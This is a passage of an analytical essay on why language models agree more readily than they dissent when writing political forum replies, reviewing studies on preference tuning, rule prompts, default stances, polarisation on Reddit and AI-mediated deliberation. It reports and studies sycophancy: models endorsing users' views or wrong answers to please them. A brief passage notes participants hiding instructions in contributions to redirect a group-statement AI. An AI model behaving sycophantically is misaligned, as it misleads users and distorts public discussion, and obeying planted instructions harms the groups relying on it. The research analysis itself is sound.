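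Most of the increase came from a part of the data in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so biased raters don't seem to have been the main cause. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and researchers suspect that this difference caused the jump. OLMo apparently learned sycophancy from responses that didn't look sycophantic. An attempt to find the problem in the data failed, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly. Preference tuning can therefore increase agreement even if nobody prefers agreeing responses, and deleting the obviously flattering examples may not help much.

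Other checkpoints suggest that sycophancy has several origins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares training stages of SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In all three, sycophancy about opinions, including answers to political questions, was lowest in the base model, which fits an origin in later training. But emotional validation jumped when developers trained the models on example responses, before any preference tuning, and the base models already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar distinction between deferring to an opinion in the prompt and abandoning a correct answer after a challenge that gives no argument. The second is mostly absent from base models.

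None of these studies used a forum audience. The obvious test is to run all four combinations of side and community on the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model. Forum replies suit this test because a base model can continue a thread without following instructions. If the agreement gap appeared only in the preference-tuned checkpoint, preference tuning would be the likely cause.

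Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that could confirm this explanation. They subtract a penalty from the reward of each agreeing response, just large enough to stop agreement from rising (0.5 in the example above). They didn't train a model this way, but someone could train two copies of a model on forum prompts, one with the penalty and one without. The difference between the two copies' agreement gaps would show how much preference tuning had contributed.

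### Rules against partisan persuasion

Developers may also train models to avoid political persuasion, or use a system prompt to tell them to avoid it. The model then refuses, adds caveats or writes a neutral comment. This could explain why a model rarely writes dissent, but it doesn't by itself explain why it writes dissent less often than agreement. A rule that affects both sides equally could change the size of an existing gap, but it wouldn't create one. For example, if the rule lowers the share of successful requests from 80% to 60% on both sides, the gap is zero before and after.

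But a rule can be fair to both parties without being fair to both agreement and dissent. One trait Anthropic has used in training includes the words "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". In a partisan forum, this would discourage pro-Clinton comments among Trump supporters and pro-Trump comments among Clinton supporters, but not comments that agree with the forum. This would produce an agreement gap with no side gap. Even the trait against rhetoric that could "unduly alter" political views may restrict dissent more, since a comment can hardly alter the views of readers who already agree with it.

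A rule against insulting people would discourage attacks more than praise. GPT-4's Reddit comments would also fit that pattern. Anthropic's traits apply to Claude, not GPT-4, so they show only that developers use rules of this kind.

Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to requests for Claude Opus 4.7. The model's score for symmetry between left-wing and right-wing topics rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, with many responses going from fully helpful to partly helpful. This is roughly what a rule applied equally to both sides should do, making responses more alike but less helpful. The requests didn't specify an audience, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rule affected dissent more than agreement.

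Researchers could send the same forum requests with three system prompts: one with no rule, one with a rule against persuading anyone, and one with a rule against challenging readers' views. Only the third should widen the agreement gap. System prompts don't remove what a model learned in training, so it would also help to repeat the test in forums for fans of two phone brands. If the model were just as reluctant to criticise a phone among its fans, a rule about politics couldn't be the main cause.

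### A default stance that makes one side easier

A model with a progressive default stance gives progressive claims a higher probability. When a user asks for the conservative case, the model has to generate claims it would not usually produce, and it may add caveats that reflect its default stance. IssueBench found that strong default stances were harder to overcome.

This explanation predicts a side gap that favours the same party in both communities, but no agreement gap once the researcher averages across communities and no wording gap once half of the requests use the opposite proposition. GPT-4 leaned toward agreement in both Reddit forums, which doesn't fit this explanation.

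There is strong evidence that other models have default stances. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen and Llama models discuss political propositions with simulated users for five turns. They varied the user's political orientation separately from the position the user defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose the same tax because it extends state power. The table shows how often the models endorsed the user's argument on the last turn.

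| User's orientation | Progressive position | Conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |
| All users | 68.4% | 26.7% |

The models preferred progressive positions, and they also preferred left-wing reasons for the same position. After adjusting for other differences, Elbouanani and colleagues estimated that left-wing users had an advantage of 13.6 percentage points over ordinary right-wing users. The advantage remained when two users argued opposite sides in the same conversation, so the models weren't only agreeing with whoever was speaking.

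The experiment measured which arguments the models accept, not how well they write for each side. A model could reject an argument and still present it well on request. In the feminism experiment, GPT-4o did have to argue, and it showed both a side gap and an agreement gap, so a default stance couldn't have been the only cause there.

Elbouanani and colleagues also changed the models' default stances. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia whose political content leans further right. Both versions used the same set of 52,304 articles. The advantage of left-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 8.6 and 0.1 points. Running the forum requests on both versions would test this explanation on its own.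 If the side gap changed and the agreement gap didn't, the default stance would explain only the side gap.

### Dissent needs a counterclaim

Cirulli and colleagues suggest that dissent is harder to formulate, which makes most sense as a claim about probability. An agreeing reply can reuse claims and phrases from the thread, which makes its next words easy to predict. A dissenting reply has to introduce something new, and there may be many possible objections, so its next words are harder to predict. The difficulty can't literally be extra computation per word, since a standard language model does about the same amount of work for each token.

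Cirulli and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most likely next token. This could reduce dissent further. Suppose six openings that lead to an objection have a probability of 10% each, and one that leads to agreement has 40%. Dissent is more likely overall, at 60%, but the model will choose the agreeing opening every time. At a high enough temperature, it would produce dissent more often than agreement. However, other temperatures gave similar results with real histories, so this effect probably doesn't explain most of the missing dissent.

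The echo explanation predicts an agreement gap on both sides. The gap is probably larger in argument strength than in stance, because a text can dissent without making a new claim, as in "No, he isn't." The explanation may also predict a small wording gap, because a text in favour of a proposition can begin by restating it.

Echoing the thread can't be a complete explanation, because Amayuelas and colleagues found weaker opposing texts even when there was no thread to echo. Chatbots have changed many people's minds by arguing against their views, so at least the better models can find good counterarguments. Finding them may still be difficult for smaller models or on unusual topics.

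To test whether the model has trouble finding a counterclaim, a researcher could supply the arguments. For each side, the prompt would list three claims with supporting evidence, which human raters from both parties had judged equally strong. The model would then only have to turn them into a comment. If the gap disappeared, finding a counterclaim was probably the obstacle. If the model had three good objections and still wrote something neutral, something else would be the cause. Measuring how many phrases each reply copies from the thread would also be useful, because an agreeing reply that only repeats its audience isn't necessarily a better argument.

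### A long thread that pulls the reply toward its own view

In the Reddit experiment, the prompt included the critic's single invented comment and a thread that could contain many comments from the candidate's supporters. As the thread gets longer, the critic's comment makes up a smaller part of the prompt, and the model may continue with the view that most of the text expresses.

The wording of the prompt may have added to this. The instruction to "reply to the last one as its author would" could mean imitating the person who wrote the last comment. The prompt then named the user to imitate, which probably resolved the ambiguity, but the first instruction wouldn't have helped GPT-4 to dissent. The published template also doesn't name the forum, so GPT-4 had to infer its audience largely from the thread.

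If the thread causes the agreement gap, the gap should grow with the number of one-sided comments and disappear without them. There should be no wording gap, and no side gap if the threads in both communities are equally one-sided.

The evidence is mixed. GPT-4's comments leaned slightly more toward the candidate as prompts grew longer, especially in r/HillaryClinton. But with real histories, a longer prompt could also mean a longer history, and most histories supported the candidate. The opening post's stance had little influence on the reply's stance, although its sentiment had more. When GPT-4 was given only the thread, its comments stayed mostly neutral, which suggests that the thread had little influence.

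In the debates that Elbouanani and colleagues ran, models endorsed conservative positions 7.3% of the time on the first turn and 26.7% on the fifth. For progressive positions, the rate rose from 40.3% to 68.4%. The users kept pressing their case on each turn, so both increases may be a response to that pressure rather than to the length of the conversation.

Testing two altered versions of the thread, with the persona unchanged, would separate these possibilities. One version keeps only the last comment, and the other is padded with neutral comments to the original length. If dissent recovers in the short version but not in the padded one, length matters. If it recovers in both, the problem was the one-sided content.

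The second test is to relabel the forum. The model would receive the same neutral thread twice, once labelled r/The_Donald and once r/HillaryClinton, so only the implied audience would differ. If changing the name were enough to produce an agreement gap, that would suggest that the model adjusts to its readers, perhaps because of training on forum text or preference tuning. If the gap appeared only when the thread contained one-sided comments, that would suggest that the comments sway the reply or supply phrases that the model repeats.

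### What interventions can show

If researchers change a model's training and the gap changes too, that is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models. But a change in training can close the gap without reversing whatever created it.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to treat political counterparts consistently, using about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person was, and a judge rewarded helpful answers. The other half were open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For these, the judge compared the response with two examples, one slanted subtly to the left and the other subtly to the right, and gave the most credit to responses halfway between them. It then multiplied this credit by a helpfulness score. A balanced and helpful response earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one earned 4, and a helpful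 but strongly slanted one earned 3.

The symmetry score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which the training hadn't used, the share of even-handed pairs rose from 82% to 98%.

The helpfulness score is an average over all responses, so it limits how large the gap can be but doesn't measure it directly. Half of the test requests asked for praise and half for criticism. With an overall average of 95.1% after training, the two halves can differ by at most 9.8 points (100% versus 90.2%). Before training, they could have differed by anywhere from 0 to 96.8 points. Phan and colleagues don't report the two halves separately, so we can't tell whether the training removed a reluctance to criticise or just made the model more helpful with everything.

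The results suggest that inability wasn't the main problem. A fairly small model learned to help with nearly all of these requests after seeing only about 1,000 prompts, so it probably already knew most of the arguments. It also didn't need a neutral default stance to do this. On a scale of policy preferences where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney 9.5, its score moved only from −8.1 to −5.0.

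Phan and colleagues never varied the audience, so none of this tests an agreement gap. They suggest that the same method could reduce sycophancy if one sycophantic and one contrarian example replaced the left-wing and right-wing ones. Nobody has reported trying this on forum replies.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) asked whether labels can limit the damage from slanted training text. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on political responses, each written from one of four editorial perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. The first copy's training data included the correct label with each response, the second's had random labels, and the third's had none. During testing, they gave the first two copies a new label, "UNBIASED".

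| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with random labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

Training on slanted text can clearly make a model less even-handed. Correct labels recovered just under half of the loss, apparently because the model learned to connect each slant with its label instead of adopting it everywhere. A forum's name might work the same way during ordinary training, if the model learns which opinions to expect there. That is a reason to try the relabelling test, but Harris and colleagues didn't vary the audience or report which side the uneven pairs favoured. The judge and the model that wrote the training text were also both versions of Claude, so the scores may partly reflect a bias towards a related model's writing.

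Their second experiment is closer to the theory of preference tuning. A user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem, and Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether it was correct. When the user was wrong, correcting them earned 1 point and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points. If the rewards were spread evenly over that range, agreeing also earned 1 point on average. The formula from Shapira and colleagues then predicts no initial change, and there was almost none. The model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time before training and 47.9% after training without labels. When the training labels stated how much the evaluator rewarded agreement, and the label was set to zero in the test, the rate fell to 21.6%. That figure is an average over nine runs, and the method worked well in six of them and failed in three.

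Fine-tuning on partisan forum comments could in principle separate the first two explanations. It should widen the agreement gap if models learn to agree from forum text, but bring back dissent if forum text contains plenty of it and preference tuning suppresses it.

Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, did this kind of training but didn't measure the gap. They trained Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, on pairs of comments and replies from 16 subreddits, including r/trump and r/Republican. A score they call sentiment alignment rose from 65.4% to 78.9%. When the trained model also received instructions about the thread, human raters gave its comments 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.71 for real comments. The most provocative comments came from the original model with the same instructions, so it didn't need partisan training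 to write provocatively.

The evidence is weak even for these results. The test set had 48 comments, and the 16 human raters each saw replies to only 10 of them. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of training passes through the data, three in one description and two in another. Sentiment alignment doesn't show whether a reply agreed with the comment above it. Labelling the same replies as agreeing or dissenting, before and after training, would have made the experiment much more informative.

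The table lists what each explanation predicts if it acts alone.

| Explanation | Agreement gap | Side gap | Wording gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text mostly agrees | Yes, already in the base model | Only if the text covers one side better | No | Most real replies in the Reddit sample were neutral. Lerner and Yvon support an early origin for a side gap only. |
| Preference tuning rewards affirmation | Yes, on both sides | No | Little or none | Tuning increased sycophancy in several open models, but no test used a forum audience. |
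| Rules discourage persuasion | Not if the rule is equal; yes if it protects readers' views | No | Yes, if it discourages attacks | Instructions made Claude more symmetrical and less helpful. |
| Default stance favours one side | No | Yes | No | Elbouanani and colleagues found a strong progressive lean, but GPT-4 favoured agreement in both Reddit forums. |
| Dissent needs a counterclaim | Yes, mainly in argument strength | No | Perhaps a small one | The gap also appears with no thread to echo, and chatbots can argue well against people's views. |
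| The thread pulls the reply | Yes, and it grows with one-sided comments | No, if threads are equally one-sided | No | Longer prompts had a slight effect, but GPT-4 stayed mostly neutral when it saw only the thread. |

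## What a tilt toward agreement does to political discussion

One agreeable reply makes little difference to a forum, but the whole discussion could change if thousands of people write with models that are quicker to agree than to dissent. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, where people from both sides post.

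### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Wang and colleagues collected 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 authors and measured how the comments changed between that autumn and the following winter. To remove changes that happen every winter, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

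Each comment's political slant score was based on counts of phrases that one party's members of Congress had used more than the other's in 2021. The scale runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), so "gun violence" lowers a comment's score and "illegal immigrants" raises it. Each commenter's average score from June to November 2021 determined whether they were classed as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning.

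Reddit doesn't record who used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues had to infer it from the text. They used a GPT-2-era detector, released by OpenAI in 2019, to estimate the probability that a person had written each comment, and labelled the 30% with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted.

The table shows the changes from autumn to winter that their regressions imply. Hostility measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", and toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the share of people who would call the comment toxic.

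| Outcome | Change in the previous winter | Change in the ChatGPT winter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Hostility, liberal-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Hostility, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |
| Toxicity, liberal-leaning authors | −0.0005 | −0.0027 | −0.0022 |
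| Toxicity, conservative-leaning authors | +0.0003 | −0.0014 | −0.0017 |

The last column shows the study's main result. Compared with the previous year, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while both groups became more civil. The changes are small. The shifts in slant are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the drops in hostility and toxicity are about 1% of their average levels. Wang and colleagues call the shift in slant substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

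Wang and colleagues also compared each reply with the replier's average slant before ChatGPT. Replies labelled AI-assisted moved further toward the side of the post they answered than other replies did. Liberals wrote more liberal replies to liberals and less liberal replies to conservatives, and conservatives likewise shifted toward the side they were answering. The shift was larger when people answered their own side, which is also who they mostly talk to, so the researchers conclude that sycophantic replies pushed the two sides apart.

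### Problems with the comparison

The two sides hardly changed during the ChatGPT winter itself, and the slight change brought them closer together. They look more polarised only because they had moved toward the centre the winter before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is relative to the earlier year.

The earlier move toward the centre may come from how the study sorted authors. Suppose someone with mixed views happened to write about gun violence in October 2021. The study would class this person as liberal partly because of those comments, and would also use them as the "before" measurement for the comparison year. By January the person is writing about something else and seems less liberal. A year later, both autumn and winter fall outside the sorting period, so no such drop appears. This is another case of regression to the mean, and it would produce the slant results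 in the table even if ChatGPT had no effect.

The sorting problem would also have its strongest effect among authors with few comments, whose averages are the noisiest, and among those with extreme averages. These groups showed the largest shifts. Less active liberals shifted by −0.0082 and active ones by −0.0022, while the most liberal third of liberals shifted by −0.0146 and the most moderate third by −0.0007. When Wang and colleagues pretended that ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, the result was almost a mirror image, with liberals moving +0.0033 and conservatives −0.0030. They treat this as evidence that no trend toward polarisation already existed, but the sorting problem would also produce this result.

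The evidence that less active authors used ChatGPT has a similar weakness. Relative to the previous year, their comments became about three words longer and scored as less human on the detector. But in the ChatGPT winter itself, the comments' average length changed by less than 0.2 words, and they scored as slightly more human than in the autumn.

The detector isn't reliable enough to settle the matter. It gave the median comment only a 16.5% probability of having a human author, although three of the four periods in the data predate ChatGPT. The paper's one confirmed example, a comment whose author says it quotes ChatGPT, scored 13%, close to the median.

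The slant measure is another problem for the finding about replies. It correlates at no more than about 0.03 with any of seven other measures of political leaning, and it records vocabulary rather than stance. A liberal who answers a post about "illegal immigrants" by defending them may well repeat the phrase, which would count as a move toward the post. Comments labelled AI-assisted are also longer, so they have more room to restate what they are answering. Repeating the analysis on comments from 2021 that the detector flags would help test this. If those replies also echo the posts they answer, ChatGPT can't be the reason.

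The civility results are more convincing, because hostility did fall in the winter after ChatGPT's release and nobody sorted the authors by hostility. The cause is less clear. The US midterm elections took place three weeks before the release, and people may have become less hostile once the campaign was over. Wang and colleagues tested whether the election date could explain the change in slant, but they report no such test for hostility. Hostility also fell most among active authors, who showed the fewest signs of using AI, and it fell in comments with the human label. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms, but a calmer political season would produce the same pattern.

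### How agreement can push groups apart

Sycophantic replies could still polarise a forum, though this study doesn't establish that they did. More agreement within each group could leave the groups further apart.

The simplest way this can happen is that forums lose dissent. Suppose two partisan forums each contain 100 comments, scored from −10 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). In the conservative forum, 60 comments score 5, 20 are neutral and 20 dissenting comments score −5, so the average is 2. The liberal forum is the mirror image, with an average of −2. If a writing tool turns half of the dissenting comments in each forum into neutral ones, the averages become 2.5 and −2.5. The distance between the forums grows from 4 points to 5, although no comment has become more extreme.

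Replies on a mixed forum like r/politics are more complicated. Suppose liberals' comments average −4, conservatives' average 4, and 80% of replies go to someone on the same side. The effect of AI assistance then depends on what counts as agreement in a reply.

| Effect of AI on a reply | Average liberal reply | Average conservative reply | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Moves it one point in the direction of the post's side | −4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
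| Moves it halfway to the post's own position | −3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

In the second row, liberals move one point to the left in 80% of their replies and one point to the right in 20%, for a net change of −0.6. In the third row, the effects of replies within a side cancel out, because moderates move outward as much as extreme members move inward. Only replies to opponents change the averages, and they bring the two sides closer. A model that adopts the position it is replying to would therefore reduce polarisation. Agreement increases polarisation when the model takes a more extreme position than the person it is agreeing with, or when it removes dissent.

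### When AI rewrites people's posts

There is much better evidence that AI makes opinions look stronger than their writers intended. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

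When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. Wang and colleagues also reported stronger opinions and more politeness, but here the researchers knew which text came from AI and could compare it with the same person's own writing. The writers also weren't replying to a thread they could agree with. The models seem to have strengthened whatever view the user gave them, which would make a dissenter's comment stronger too. The experiment is therefore evidence that AI can widen the distance between sides, but not that it favours agreement over dissent.

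The writers did little to prevent this. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, although most said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and selecting the closest to the writer's stance reduced it further, to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without this selection step, so developers may have little reason to adopt it.

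In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of shift, which moves everyone in the same direction. They told nine models to improve old Twitter posts, or turn short arguments into posts, while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour), and the shift was the new score minus the old one.

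Most models shifted opinions on most topics. When improving Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Clinton and Trump, so a preference for one party can't fully explain the shift, which looks more like a wording gap. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the shifts (0.41). On atheism, for example, the models expressed a positive opinion but tended to move posts against it.

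These shifts are measurements of what the models wrote. Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to estimate what the shifts would do to opinion in a social network. Each simulated person repeatedly updates their opinion:

- New opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they see from others

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, AI rewrites every opinion before anyone else sees it:

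- Opinion others see = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

ν is the opinion toward which the AI pulls every post, and a lower m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence people exert and receive is balanced, the average opinion eventually moves by:

- Long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The one-off shift is the change in the average opinion when the AI rewrites everyone's original opinion once. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the AI pulls toward 0.8 and m is 0.9. Rewriting then moves the average by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the long-run shift is about 0.076. The shift grows because people absorb slightly altered opinions, and the AI then alters the opinions they pass on. If λ is 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off shift.

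Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma. When 60% of users relied on AI for every post about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The users' opinions, stubbornness and use of AI were invented, and the study didn't measure whether reading rewritten posts changed anyone's mind. The 8.9 is the largest result from a set of assumptions, not an estimate for any actual platform. The simple formula also always pulls opinions toward a single point, so it can't represent what Röttger and colleagues found, which was an assistant pushing both sides outward.

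A separate part of the study tested X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok, xAI's chatbot, add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, and GPT-5.4 labelled the stance of the 1,170 claims Grok produced. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's stance and 4% opposed it.

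Grok agreed with posts on both sides far more often than it contradicted them, but it agreed more with the pro-life side. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced this difference between the sides to one line in X's prompt, an instruction to give insights that challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The posts are about a decade old and cover one topic, but the result shows that a single line in a platform's prompt can change which side gets more support.

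### Whether minority views survive in group statements

Some tools are designed to produce agreement. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a group write their opinions on an issue, and the AI drafts statements the group might endorse. The members criticise a draft, and the AI revises it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that the system chooses between drafts by simulating an election, using a ranking of the drafts for each participant.

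In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues say that the system gave dissenting voices a prominent place rather than simply appealing to the majority. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants chose the AI statement 56% of the time and thought it presented the majority's position better, but that it was no better or worse than the human statement at including the minority's. The two accounts are compatible, because a statement can include dissent without including more of it than a human mediator would.

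An election can also remove dissent that a draft has included. Suppose seven people support a plan and three object to its cost. Statement A endorses the plan, while statement B endorses it and records the objection. The seven slightly prefer A, and the three strongly prefer B. A wins a majority vote because rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels. The three may get their objection into the next draft through criticism, but the majority's rankings can still keep it out of the final one.

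Summaries of public consultations raise the same concern on a larger scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions that people in the US had written about ten questions, and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority views. An average score can hide this. If 90 people rate how well a summary represents them at 0.8 out of 1, and another 10 rate it at 0.2, the average is still 0.74, so the minority's score has to be reported separately. General-purpose LLMs were also poor judges of the summaries. Their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with people's, so the researchers trained a judge on 3,600 human evaluations.

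AI can increase agreement even when it only guides the conversation. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a proposed choice than groups without one, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. At the higher of the two reported odds ratios (4.75), if half of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, 83% of the groups with one would be. The facilitator may have helped people resolve their differences, or it may have made holding out less comfortable. Asking people privately what they think after the vote could distinguish these explanations, which vote counts can't do.

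Simulated groups are an unreliable way to test such tools. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents reach agreement more often than the human groups they are supposed to reproduce. A tool that appears to preserve dissent among agents may therefore have been tested on very little of it. Another risk is deliberate manipulation, which Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examined in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* by studying how participants could hide instructions in their contributions to suppress other opinions or redirect the group's statement.

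### Simulated majorities and silence

People may also stop dissenting because they think they are outnumbered. In her classic 1974 account, the German survey researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. She argued that people fear isolation, so they watch for signs of which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their side is losing speak less, which makes their side look even smaller and discourages others who share their view. Later research has mostly found a weak effect, but it matters here because automated accounts can change how large each side looks.

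To see how the spiral would work, suppose a forum has 100 members, of whom 55 hold the prevailing view and always comment. The other 45 dissent, but each comments only if dissent makes up some minimum share of the comments. That minimum varies evenly across the dissenters from 0% to 45%. At first, all 45 comment, so dissent makes up 45% of the comments.

Someone then adds 20 automated accounts that support the prevailing view. Dissent falls to 45 of 120 comments, or 37.5%. That share is too low for seven or eight of the dissenters, who stop commenting. Their silence lowers the share again, and more dissenters drop out. The process ends with 25 dissenters still commenting, who make up 25% of the discussion, although all 45 still hold the same opinion. The automated comments directly caused 7.5 points of the 20-point fall, and dissenters falling silent caused the rest.

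This requires automated comments to pass as human, which they often can. Cirulli and colleagues couldn't distinguish GPT-4's Reddit comments from real ones by reading them. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, 948 people from a representative British sample compared answers that politicians and other public figures had given on the BBC's *Question Time* with a language model's imitations. They rated the imitations as more authentic. But neither experiment measured whether people became less willing to speak.

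A tilt toward agreement could have a similar effect without any campaign. If writing tools soften people's dissent into neutral remarks, other dissenters will see fewer allies than they have. The tilt also makes it slightly easier to generate a fake crowd of supporters than a fake crowd of critics.

AI might also help people who feel outnumbered to speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two kinds of help for junior members of groups with more senior colleagues. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also rewrote their private messages and posted them as its own, the juniors wrote more but felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. The seniors often dismissed messages from the AI, and the juniors no longer felt the arguments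 were theirs. AI dissent may therefore make disagreement feel more normal, but it can't replace a person the group has to answer.

### Civil replies and dissent on request

The tilt toward agreement may also have benefits. Many people avoid political forums because of the abuse, so a more polite forum could attract a wider range of opinions, even if each AI-assisted comment is a little too agreeable. Lower hostility is the most robust of Wang and colleagues' results, regardless of its cause.

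AI can also disagree in ways that improve a discussion. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked more than 3,000 people in the US and UK to state their position on the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument to each person's position. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it was open to compromise and which party its author seemed to support.

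They counted a reply as high-quality if it was respectful, avoided partisan attacks, and either gave a clear reason or showed willingness to compromise. A respectful tone raised the share of such replies by 9 percentage points, evidence by 6 and openness to compromise by 5. Combining all three with no mention of a party raised the estimated share from 24% to 47%. When the researchers compared only the roughly 150 people who saw the best combination with a similar number who saw the worst, the increase was smaller, from 29% to 47%. Evidence and respect also made people more open to other views on the issue.

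No version of the counterargument changed people's positions more than any other. The counterarguments may still have affected opinion, but the experiment couldn't measure this because everyone received one. For the same reason, it can't show whether respectful dissent leads to a better discussion than agreement would. It does show that people respond better to dissent when it is courteous.

An AI that openly introduces missing views may also help. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot increased the variety of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. Without specific instructions, models tend to repeat the same few arguments, so the benefit probably depends on telling the bot to find what a discussion lacks.

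Finally, anyone who wants dissent can get it. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* had GPT-4 write persuasive messages in the voice of each US party and tested them on 4,955 people. The messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more so on some issues. Even a model that usually fails to dissent adds only a few attempts. If it succeeds 55% of the time when asked for a supporting comment and 28% of the time when asked for an opposing one, roughly as in the Reddit experiment, a user who keeps trying will need on average about 1.8 attempts for support and 3.6 for dissent. A clearer instruction would probably reduce both numbers.

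The extra attempts take a few seconds, which hardly matters to a political campaign or a committed activist. They matter more to casual users, who often accept the first draft, as most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment did. A tilt toward agreement would therefore do little to stop organised propaganda and would mostly affect people with a mild objection who ask a chatbot to help them express it.
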